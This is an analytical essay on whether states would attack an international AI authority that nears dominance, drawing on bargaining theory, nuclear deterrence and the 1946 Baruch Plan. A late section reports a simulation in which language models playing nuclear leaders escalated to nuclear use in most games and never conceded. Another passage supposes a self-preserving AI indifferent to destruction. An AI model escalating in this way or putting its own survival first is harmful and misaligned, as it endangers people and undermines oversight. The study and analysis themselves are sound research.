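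If the authority had a monopoly, governments could also lose some of their best clues about how capable AI has become. Companies today release models to win customers, so anyone can test those models and compare them with a rival's. The authority would not have to release its models, and there would be no rival models to compare them with. Member states might still have staff inside the authority, but other states would rely on satellites and spies.

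Good spies might make an attack less likely. Delaney suggests that people who want rival powers to hold each other back should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, partly to let each side see what the other is doing. Reassuring outsiders this way would be risky for an AI authority, because a spy who can read its research plans may also be able to copy its model weights.

### Whether faster progress would be safer

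Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about what makes the approach to very powerful AI dangerous in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is ambiguity. States that cannot tell how far their rivals have got will assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in repeated crises between 1945 and 1962. The longer this lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. Kreps therefore thinks faster progress would be safer if everyone could follow it, and that AGI itself might then help governments predict how a crisis would unfold. She envisions many separate systems with shared standards and considers a single AGI under UN control implausible.

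Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks the speed of AI development is itself dangerous, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety and security, and governments have less time to understand what is happening. He expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, whereas Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away.

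The sudden-jump calculation favours Brundage. The same overall risk can lead the states to attack if it is concentrated in fewer periods. Over twenty periods with a 5 percent chance of dominance in each, the authority has about a 64 percent chance of becoming dominant, the same as over two periods with a 40 percent chance in each. In the slow case the authority can keep the states peaceful by giving them 72.5 percent of the stake while they wait. In the fast case the most they can get by waiting is 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 5, or 3.7, so they attack.

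Kreps's argument is stronger when rivals advance together. If two countries both reach AGI quickly and each can see that the other has done so, neither gains much of an advantage, and a long period of guesswork ends. Outsiders facing a monopoly authority cannot reach this outcome, because only one side is advancing. Kreps also assumes that governments and competing companies can observe signs of progress such as benchmark results and the scale of training. Kaplan's remarks about public estimates suggest that outsiders have been misjudging the scale of training, and METR's difficulties suggest that better access would not remove all the doubt.

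### When transparency calms and when it gives a reason to strike

Clearer information can start a war as well as prevent one. Suppose the states know that the risk of dominance in the coming period is either 2 percent or 20 percent, but not which. If they think the low figure twice as likely, the average risk is 8 percent. That is under their limit of 11 percent, so they stay peaceful. An inspection that revealed the true figure would lead to war one time in three. If they think the high figure twice as likely, the average is 14 percent and they attack straight away. An inspection would now prevent war one time in three. In this example, transparency helps when states already fear the worst and does harm when they are complacent. (An inspection that came back with 20 percent would at least let them act before it was too late, so they might want it anyway.)

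Transparency works best if it comes before the authority has decided what to build. States that can see each step can threaten to respond to it, and the threat may be enough to deter the authority, as Debs and Monteiro found. Inspectors who arrive when the dangerous work is almost complete can only tell states how little time is left. An authority close to dominance would therefore have good reason to refuse inspection. Daley similarly argues that if the United States or China expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, it would have no incentive to accept monitoring that would warn its rival.

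Inspection can also reveal military secrets. Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival also shows it where to strike. In 1963 Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and Moscow offered three, partly because inspectors could also spy. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspecting. AI companies have a similar commercial worry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that publishing the company's loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. For an authority, a full list of data centres would reassure its members but also give any attacker a list of targets.

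Better monitoring can even encourage the work it is meant to prevent, as Bas and Coe found for nuclear programmes, partly because a state that can detect cheating can also offer concessions in return for stopping. In a later paper, Bas and Coe argue that such deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. The later deal has to be more generous, and the threat of immediate attack enforces it. A government that expects the later offer will turn down the early one and continue its programme. An AI authority might likewise keep building until states could see how close it was to success. If the last step were fast, they might not have time to make the offer.

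## Whether superior AI would leave nuclear-armed states defenceless

In most of the examples so far, the states' fighting value (w) falls to 0 once the authority becomes dominant. That may be wrong for the nine states with nuclear weapons, because a government that can still destroy its opponent's cities has something to bargain with, however far it has fallen behind in AI.

Whether superior AI would leave nuclear-armed states defenceless depends largely on whether they keep a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that this capability matters more than who builds AGI first, and that as long as it survives, the winner of an AGI race will not rule the world. Like most writers on the subject, they are writing about a race between the United States and China.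 An international authority would threaten other countries' arsenals only if it, or the member running it, used its AI for military work, but outsiders could hardly rule that out.

### How AI might disarm a nuclear power

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways an attacker with superior AI could leave a nuclear-armed state defenceless. The attacker could destroy all of the state's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could cut the communications that leaders need to order a launch, or it could build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliatory strike.

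Submarines are the hardest targets. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might detect their faint traces by combining data from thousands of sensors. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes hypothetical satellites that spot the wakes of moving submarines by radar and find stationary ones by laser, down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Satellites would see each submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it from then on. The attacker would have to find every submarine, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

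Missile launchers that move by road are easier to find. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is well suited to recognising a vehicle in a mass of images. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train on. Command systems may also be vulnerable. A bunker 700 metres underground may survive a missile, but the people in it still have to send orders out, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider a cyberattack on command systems perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation.

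AI might also weaken a nuclear power while leaving its weapons intact. A self-reinforcing lead in AI could spread to other technologies and quickly change the balance of power, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). The leading state could also manipulate a rival politically, according to a LessWrong post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*. It could use AI-written propaganda to persuade the rival's elite that resistance was hopeless, while making a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war.

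### Fearon's case that deterrence would survive

In a chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to end the protection that nuclear weapons give. In the past, the larger and richer side could usually defeat its enemy's army and then do as it liked. Nuclear weapons can destroy the richer side's cities even if its army is winning. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of the United States', and its economy is tiny compared with either country's. Without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, it would be almost helpless against a determined great power. With them it is quite safe from invasion, and it has kept its weapons even though the United States has thousands more.

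Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches and nuclear confrontations to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting risk. A poor state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a rich one, so even explosive economic growth would not let the authority's members safely invade a nuclear power.

A disarming strike would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of weapons at nearly the same moment. That would take thousands of steps, and the attacker could not test the whole strike beforehand, whereas the operators of an air traffic system, which is also very complex, can run it and fix what goes wrong. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work would be only 37 percent. A real plan could tolerate some failures, but Fearon argues that the attacker would not know the true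 odds, however good its simulations.

Defenders could also make the task harder, often without advanced AI. If a general chose between plans by tossing a coin in private, an AI could not predict the choice because it would lack the necessary information. Governments could isolate their command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and issue codes on paper. A cyberattack that still got through would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to bomb them or overthrow the government. Decoys would give the attacker more targets to bomb.

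Even a perfect missile shield would not leave nuclear-armed states defenceless, because they could deliver bombs in other ways. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and a government could smuggle in small nuclear devices and hide them. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently partly because it worries about American missile defence. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the great powers could keep theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

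Fearon draws on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a 2023 book in which Edward Geist makes a stronger claim about sensor fusion, the task of combining readings from many sensors into a single picture. An attacker would need to do this to find every weapon. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that no AI could do it well enough for a splendid first strike, because the sensors miss some information and combining the rest may be too complex even for a quantum computer. Results of this kind usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, so good guesses might still be possible. However, if a guess missed even one submarine, that submarine could destroy dozens of the attacker's cities.

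Fearon is also sceptical about less direct ways that AI could leave states defenceless. He argues that AI might design a brilliant weapon, but people would still have to build the factories, change the army's habits and settle thousands of small disputes. He concedes that there would be no real defence against political manipulation if AI could persuade huge majorities to support whatever its owner wanted, but he considers this fanciful and expects more distrust and division instead.

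He accepts that AI might make a first strike more likely to succeed without making it reliable. He thinks leaders would rarely take that risk outside a crisis, though the better odds could make them quicker to fire during one. Countermeasures are also dangerous. Goldstein and Salib point out that a frightened government might let junior commanders launch on their own authority, or build a "dead hand" that launches automatically. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system of this sort, called Perimetr, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Such systems would help a state keep its deterrent but raise the risk of accidental nuclear war.

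### Whether superintelligence could get round these defences

Fearon likens some arguments about superintelligence to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along, because whatever defence he proposes, someone can imagine an AI that defeats it. He adds that anyone who really believed in a superintelligence with unlimited powers would have to try to destroy all work on it, everywhere and at once, since they could not trust even their own government with it. His more careful critics argue about cost and speed without assuming unlimited powers.

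Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has been out of reach because it costs too much, not because it is physically impossible, and that AI could lower the cost for one side only. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the lagging country still pays $1 million per missile, that country cannot overcome the defence by building more missiles.

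In the example, AI would have to make the interceptor a hundred times cheaper. Pimpale expects costs to fall about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's. Research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending at two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would still be between a third and a half of what they are now, so the rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Interceptors in orbit are also useless unless they are near the launch. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to stop one North Korean missile reliably. At that ratio, the tens of thousands that Pimpale has in mind might stop a few dozen missiles launched together. That could still matter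 after a first strike, when the shield would have to stop only the surviving missiles.

Speed is a bigger problem for Fearon's argument, because the defences he lists take time to put in place. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the critical question is whether AI turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Those states would notice if a rival filled the oceans with sensors or put thousands of interceptors into orbit, but they might not notice if it got much better at analysing the intelligence it already had. In that case a state could lose its deterrent without knowing that it needed to respond. Even so, the attacker's forces would have to test their plans and rehearse thousands of steps, and Winter-Levy doubts that any military could do this as fast as the technology changed.

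How sure would an attacker need to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike:

V = [I + (1 − π)D]/π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the loss from acting, whatever the outcome. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If π is 50 percent, the prize must be worth at least 102, which is more than D. If π is 95 percent, the prize needs to be worth only about 6. But a 95 percent chance of complete success is very different from a strike that destroys 95 percent of the weapons, which would leave China with about 30 of its roughly 600 warheads.

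The paper contrasts this standoff with an AGI race, which it assumes would leave the loser with almost nothing and no credible way to hit back. Fearon would reply that the loser still has its missiles. But missiles deter the winner only if it has something to lose. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that AI can run in many places and restart from backups after a war, so an AI that cared only about its own survival might accept terrible destruction. An international authority has no cities of its own either, but its member governments would fear for theirs, which gives outsiders a reason to want those governments firmly in charge of it.

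The LessWrong post takes a position between Fearon and his critics. It argues that even a large technological lead would probably not make a first strike certain enough to risk, but that nuclear weapons are mainly a way to gain time. China could use the time because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a huge arsenal but little AI, and might decline as the Soviet Union did, without a military defeat. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or dominate. Fearon's argument is more convincing on whether anyone would risk a disarming strike than on how long an arsenal could protect a state with no advanced AI.

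### What the dispute means for the fighting value

For a nuclear-armed state, fighting includes the threat of nuclear war, so a secure arsenal supports its fighting value even if the rest of its forces become obsolete. Call the share of the stakes that a state would keep after the authority became dominant its guaranteed floor, f. Putting f in place of w(next) in the earlier condition, peace needs

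w(now) ≤ (1 − δ) + δf

The table applies this with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9. The floors are illustrative.

| State | Floor (f) | Attacks only if fighting now is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed, and its arsenal stays secure | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Nuclear-armed, but its arsenal becomes useless | 0 | 0.1 |
| No nuclear weapons | 0 | 0.1 |

If Fearon is right, nuclear-armed states have little reason to strike, because they would have to expect a war today to win them nearly half of what is at stake. That is implausible if the authority's hosts can retaliate with nuclear weapons. On his critics' view, a much smaller expected gain would be enough to justify a strike, though war with a nuclear-armed host might not offer even that.

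The floor may be lower than 0.4, however, because a state's nuclear threats are credible only over things it would risk its own cities for. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They expect a country that lost the AGI race to lose influence abroad but keep control of its own territory. If territory and the survival of the government made up only a tenth of what was at stake, the limit in the first row would be 0.19.

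States without nuclear weapons would be exposed whether or not superior AI left nuclear-armed states defenceless. They have reason to fight even when fighting offers them very little, but they are also the least able to do so effectively. For most of them, attacking an authority backed by great powers would probably be worth less than 0.1. If deterrence holds, such a government might get more protection from building a nuclear weapon than from attacking a data centre.

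A state with a large nuclear arsenal but little AI, as the LessWrong post describes Russia, may be the most dangerous. It can do enormous damage today but may expect to lose that power. Participants at the meeting behind the Federation of American Scientists report worried about the pressure to use weapons before losing them. A slow decline would give the state time to adapt or bargain, but it would have much less time if a sudden advance in AI threatened to expose its submarines and launchers.

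### Why a false belief could be enough

In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the defence analyst Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so the danger need not be real to prompt an attack. Enthusiasts credit AGI with irresistible offensive power, invulnerable defences, explosive growth and the ability to reprogram a rival's politics. A leader who believed this about a rival's AGI might attack even if Fearon were right about every technical point.

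A variation on the example shows how likely leaders must think the loss of their arsenal is before they attack. Suppose a state would keep 0.4 of the stake if its arsenal stayed secure and nothing if the arsenal became useless, and could get 0.3 by fighting today. With a discount factor of 0.9, its leaders attack if they think the arsenal is more than 44 percent likely to become useless by the next period. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to 27 percent.

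Mueller recalls that Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and finds it plausible that China's leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the AGI race. But he thinks they might also be content to let the Americans go first and then put the technology to better use, or might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Most leaders also avoid large risks when they recognise them.

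Mueller advises whoever leads the race to AGI not to oversell what it will do. AI companies have the opposite incentive, because bold predictions attract investors. The founders of an authority would face a similar temptation. To persuade parliaments to fund it, they might promise that nobody would be able to defy it, but foreign governments would hear that promise too and might see it as a reason to attack.

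Leaders can also underestimate a rival's power. After the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive traces, and analysts disagreed over whether they came from a weapon. In the Federation of American Scientists report, Ankit Panda writes that President Truman seems to have kept doubting, well after 1949, that the Soviet Union had the bomb. Panda expects that news of an AI breakthrough might also spread slowly. Governments that refused to believe in the authority's power would not attack, even if they had good reason to fear it.

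### What language models did in a simulated power shift

Nobody can run an experiment on presidents facing a rising AI authority, but in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

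In each turn, both players assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from it. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. At the nuclear levels, an accident sometimes escalated a player's action beyond what it had chosen.

Two of the seven scenarios concerned a rising power and a declining one. In every game that used them, Payne found the reasoning that preventive-war theory predicts, namely that it is better to act before the balance of power shifts.

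The result is weaker than it sounds. These games belonged to a group of nine that also included a scenario about alliances, so "every game" means fewer than nine. The instructions also supplied much of the reasoning. The declining power was told that looking weak would speed its decline, and the rising power was told that this was its moment. In one game, Claude, playing the rising power, wrote that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", although in Fearon's theory a rising power has strong reason to wait.

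Payne answers the general charge of priming by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions. That is a fair defence of the findings about their different styles, but it doesn't help here, because all three behaved alike on this point. Talk of acting now also didn't always lead to action. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in its three power-transition games and lost them all.

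The models were also poor stand-ins for human leaders. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, whereas no government has used them in war since 1945. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

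## Why states that agree to an authority might later turn on it

States that can see domination coming can refuse to create the authority, leaving nothing to attack. No objection to the case for preventive war is stronger, and the closest precedent supports it. When the United States proposed an international atomic authority in 1946, the Soviet Union rejected the proposal, and the two countries did not go to war over it.

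But refusing to join makes sense only if the states would be better off without an authority. In the earlier example, fighting is worth 5 to the states, and an authority with a 5 percent chance per period of becoming dominant can keep them peaceful by giving them 72.5 percent of the stake. Suppose that without an authority they expect an unregulated AI race with a fair chance of disaster, and value their prospects at 0.3 of the stake per period, or 3 in total. They would then do better to join, even though the authority is more likely than not to dominate them within fourteen periods.

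Suppose a breakthrough raises the risk to 20 percent per period, well above the 11 percent that the states can accept. They would then attack the authority, even though they were right to join it when the risk was lower.

### When power can change hands without war

States that found an authority hand over sources of power, such as chips, researchers and the right to inspect. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models this kind of bargain with two states dividing territory. In each period, one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or fights. The more territory a state holds, the better its chances in a later war.

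Each concession makes the next demand harder to resist, but a state under pressure still concedes if each demand is small enough. No single concession is worth a war, and conceding gives the state another period of peace with what it has left.

In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. The proposing state can then take an additional c(1−δ)² of the territory each period, where c is the other side's one-off cost of war and δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9 and c is 1, which is equivalent to the 0.1 per period in the earlier example, it takes a hundredth of the territory each period. A state that began with half would lose everything in fifty periods without a war. If the territory conferred no power, the same state would give up a tenth of the territory at once and nothing afterwards. When territory does confer power, fear of later demands makes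 the state concede less at a time, but it keeps conceding.

By the same logic, a treaty that transferred control of AI in small steps might never provoke a war, yet its members might still end up as subjects of the authority. In Fearon's model, power stops shifting at a rough balance if extra resources improve the odds of victory only a little. If they improve the odds a lot, the side that starts well ahead ends up with everything or nearly everything. AI that helps to build better AI seems closer to the second case, because a small lead could grow into a large one, though Fearon's model does not include self-improving technology.

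War becomes possible when one small transfer suddenly shifts the odds of winning. Fearon imagines two capitals with a river halfway between them. Each state can defend itself while it holds its own bank, but a state that loses its bank soon loses the war. Once the other army had crossed the river, its promise to go no further would not be credible. Powell cites the fate of Czechoslovakia in the 1938 Munich crisis as an example of bargaining over future power.

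However, Fearon's result also requires one side to be unhappy enough with the present division to fight over it, which helps the objection. Otherwise the side that would suffer from the jump refuses, and the present division stays in place. States would therefore usually refuse an authority with a visible path to sudden dominance. War would follow only if some government preferred fighting to leaving AI uncontrolled, as it might if it thought a rival's AI project could kill everyone. The jump may also become visible only after everyone has signed.

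### Negotiating the shift itself

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state does not offer to rise less. In his model, two states divide both a territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war over it. They never fight, however large or fast the coming shift in power would have been, because the rising state can hand over enough of those resources to make its later restraint believable. A shift in power is therefore not enough to explain a war, and something must also have prevented the two sides from bargaining over the shift or made that bargain not worth making.

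Chadefaux gives historical examples. In the eighteenth century the French foreign minister, Choiseul, kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States limited its fast-growing fleet, destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France, West Germany and four neighbours put their coal and steel industries, on which any war effort would depend, under a common High Authority. The Authority could fine its members but could not physically force them to obey.

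He also suspects that many dangerous shifts never happen, because states hold back when they expect a hostile reaction. This is plausible but hard to test, since almost any war that did not happen could count as evidence for it. Making shifts smaller has a little experimental support. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game in which one player's odds of winning a fight rose between the stages. Preventive wars were less common when the shift was smaller, though the players had far less at stake than states do.

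Chadefaux's list of obstacles is more worrying for an AI authority because some capabilities, such as model weights, can't be divided into small parts. His own example of such a capability is a state's first nuclear weapon.

Unequal patience is another obstacle to avoiding war. In the earlier example, the authority could prevent war by giving up more than six periods' worth of the stake and then keeping everything. With a discount factor of 0.9, this path is worth 5 to the authority and fighting is worth 3. If its leaders were less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5, the path would be worth about 0.02 and fighting 0.6, so they would refuse to make the concessions. Chadefaux concludes that the most dangerous combination is a patient declining state and an impatient rising one. He suggests that this might describe a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, though he admits that a government's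 discount rate is hard to observe. If he is right, his suggestion counts against the coalition of democracies that MacAskill and Hadshar prefer, because China, an autocracy, would begin outside it.

A concession to one state may also weaken the rising side against another. Chadefaux shows this in a deliberately simple model with three states and no alliances. The state in the middle may fight a declining neighbour because the concessions needed to satisfy that neighbour would leave it too weak in a separate dispute with the third state. An AI authority would have this difficulty with every member and every outsider. Giving China enough chips to feel safe might alarm Japan, and would leave the authority with fewer chips for staying ahead of anyone who cheated.

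### How consent breaks down

Negotiators can allow only for the shift in power they expect when they sign, and they will set computing caps, inspection schedules and voting shares accordingly. If better algorithms then deliver in one year the progress negotiators expected in ten, the authority may approach dominance while keeping every rule. Its members will want to renegotiate, but they will have no violation to complain about, and the authority will gain from every month of delay.

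Governments also change. Chadefaux points out that a leader who agrees to a schedule of concessions cannot bind a successor who values military power for its own sake. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed a naval treaty that many right-wing politicians and army officers considered treason, and a gunman shot him later that year. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the earlier Washington naval treaty. A member of an AI authority might elect a government that had always opposed joining, or the authority's board might get a chairman whom the founders would never have trusted.

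A leading member could capture the authority without breaking the treaty by supplying most of the engineers, hosting most of the chips and writing the security rules on who may see what. The other members, which had agreed to share power among a group of states, would then be under the control of a single state.

Some states might join only because a stronger one threatened to cut off their supply of chips or close its markets to them. They would sign because refusing looked worse at the time, whether or not they could accept the terms for long. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 because the Allies threatened to resume the war, and it rearmed once it thought it could do so without being punished.

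Outsiders, such as China in the case of an eight-democracy project, are the clearest exception to the objection, because nobody needs their consent.

### The atomic authority of 1946

The Americans who designed the atomic authority thought hard about what would happen if it failed. David Lilienthal and a board of consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, drew up the design for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, rejects both a bare promise not to use atomic weapons and reliance on inspection alone. It proposes an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and operate every dangerous plant. States and companies could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence.

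Cheating would be easier to spot if only the Authority could own uranium mines, because anyone else's mine would be a warning sign. If states could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out what each mine was really for.

The board worried more that a member would seize the Authority's plants and stockpiles than that the Authority would dominate its members. A UN guard could offer little more than token resistance to the army of the country where a plant stood. The board therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among nations to create a "strategic balance". If one government seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs and could arm themselves too. Proposals to spread AI data centres among an authority's members rest on the same idea.

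This arrangement also protected members from the Authority, because any host could take back what stood on its soil. But it depended on seized facilities taking a long time to become useful. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, estimated that a country could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so other states would have some time to respond. A government that seized a data centre containing usable model weights, however, might be able to run the AI the same day.

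Baruch's speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the board's design but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a punishment. Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke its agreement on atomic energy, because an atomic attack could come before a debate was over.

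There was a good reason to remove the veto, since the rules would otherwise not have applied to the most powerful states. But the veto was also the Soviet Union's main protection against a United Nations in which the United States had far more friends. Under the board's plan, a member that distrusted the Authority could at least have seized the plants on its own territory. Baruch's plan would have made that a punishable offence, and the Soviet Union could not have blocked the punishment.

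### Why neither side would go first

The two governments also disagreed about the order of the steps. In the American plan, the Authority would begin with raw materials, sending geologists into every country that might have uranium, and turn to the plants later. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only when the whole system was working, and it would release its secrets in stages too. Baruch explained that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it".

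The Acheson-Lilienthal board acknowledged that the United States would have an advantage if the plan broke down, because there would be atomic plants on American soil throughout the transition. The board expected the American monopoly to disappear anyway, and the situation to change profoundly over the following five to twenty years.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and requiring them to destroy any they had. They would consider how to ensure compliance only after that, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto. That July he told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the Security Council could impose any sanctions, according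 to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Authority surveys and takes control of uranium, including the Soviet Union's | States ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones |
| Later | The United States hands over its plants and gives up its bombs | States agree on how to check compliance |
| If the bargain collapses in between | The Soviet Union has opened its territory, and the United States is still ahead | The United States has destroyed its bombs, and nobody has checked the Soviet Union |

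Each side asked the other to rely on a promise. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947), Gromyko complained that the American proposals were meant to secure a monopoly for one country and put off the ban indefinitely. By contrast, the majority on the UN's Atomic Energy Commission insisted in its report, in a Soviet copy published by the Wilson Center (1946), that a ban alone could not protect complying states from cheats and must form part of a wider treaty on control.

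On Chadefaux's reasoning, the United States and the Soviet Union should have traded small, matching concessions, perhaps a few bombs for access to a few mines. The board thought many schedules could work and left the choice to negotiators. But the concessions did not match well, because the Soviet Union could not hide a mine again once the Authority's geologists had mapped it, while Americans who had dismantled a bomb would still know how to build one. Giving up the last few bombs would also have been a large step, like Fearon's river, because a country with even a handful had an enormous advantage over a country with none.

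The Soviet position did soften a little. In November 1946, according to cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to support permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. But those bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system. On December 30 the Commission adopted its report, including the ban on the veto, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote must have confirmed to Moscow that it could expect to be outvoted in a body where it had no veto. The Soviet Union still had a veto in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

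The public argument over the Baruch Plan centred on the order of its steps, and neither side found a sequence that the other would accept. But Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American weapons either. If he was right, a fairer schedule would mainly have removed an excuse both governments had for rejecting the plan, and probably would not have saved it.

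The Soviet Union could refuse because it could protect itself by building its own bomb. It tested one in 1949, although some Americans had talked of attacking before it could. A state with no realistic hope of building the strongest AI would not have that alternative. If it refused to join, the authority might simply grow without it.

### The Senate balance and the American union

States that have already joined a union can no longer prevent it by refusing to join. The American slave states had helped found a federal government whose constitution protected slavery in several ways. In 1860 and 1861, eleven of them seceded to keep human beings as property. About four million people were enslaved in the United States at the time.

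*Political Stability and Civil War* (1998), by the political scientist Barry Weingast, explains the timing as a commitment problem. The free states had more people and therefore more seats in the House of Representatives. They could promise to leave slavery alone, but a later majority could break the promise. In Weingast's account, the slaveholders relied instead on the Senate, where each state has two seats regardless of population. While there were as many slave states as free ones, southern senators could block any federal law against slavery.

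Congress preserved this balance by admitting new states roughly in pairs. In 1819 the House voted to admit Missouri only if it gradually ended slavery, but the Senate rejected that condition. The next year Congress admitted Maine as a free state and allowed Missouri to keep slavery. In 1846 and 1847 the House voted to ban slavery from any land won from Mexico, but the Senate never passed the ban. By 1848 there were fifteen free states and fifteen slave states.

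The balance ended in 1850, when California joined as a free state without a slave state to match it. Southern politicians tried to restore it, and in 1854 they and their northern allies repealed an old ban on slavery in the territory that included Kansas. Settlers there were soon killing one another over whether to allow slavery. The repeal also outraged many northern voters and led to the founding of the Republican Party, which wanted to keep slavery out of all the western territories. Minnesota and Oregon then joined as free states, and by 1859 there were eighteen free states and fifteen slave states.

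Abraham Lincoln won the presidency for the Republicans in November 1860 without carrying a single slave state. He said he would not interfere with slavery where it existed, but before he took office in March, seven states declared that they had left the Union. In Weingast's terms, they had lost their veto and expected to get weaker. More free states would join, and a Republican president could appoint judges and officials throughout the South and might win support among white southerners who owned no slaves. Slaveholders who intended to leave had reason to do so before they grew weaker.

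In early 1861 Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states, and Lincoln said he had no objection. None of the seven states that had seceded came back. The amendment was about as formal as a promise can be, but it would not have restored their power to block laws. It also offered them nothing in the western territories, so they may have rejected it because they wanted slavery to spread rather than because they thought the North would break its word.

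The Southern states' secession was not in itself an attack. The American Civil War began in April 1861, when Confederate guns fired on Fort Sumter, a federal fort in the harbour of Charleston, South Carolina. A state that left an AI authority might have a similar dispute with it over who owns the machines in a data centre on the state's territory.

### How far secession fits the theory

All fifteen slave states had lost the Senate balance that gave them a veto, but only seven seceded before the fighting began. Four more seceded after Lincoln called for troops, and four never did. Nearly half the people in the first seven were enslaved, compared with about one in seven in the four that stayed. The size of the slaveholders' stake seems to explain which states seceded first better than the loss of the veto, which affected all fifteen.

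The balance may also have mattered less than Weingast suggests. The 1854 repeal passed the Senate four years after the free states gained their majority there, because many northern Democrats voted with the South. Slaveholders had been relying on a national party as well as on the number of states, and that party split in 1860. Members of an AI authority might likewise find that what had really protected them was a friendly government in the leading state, and lose that protection in one election.

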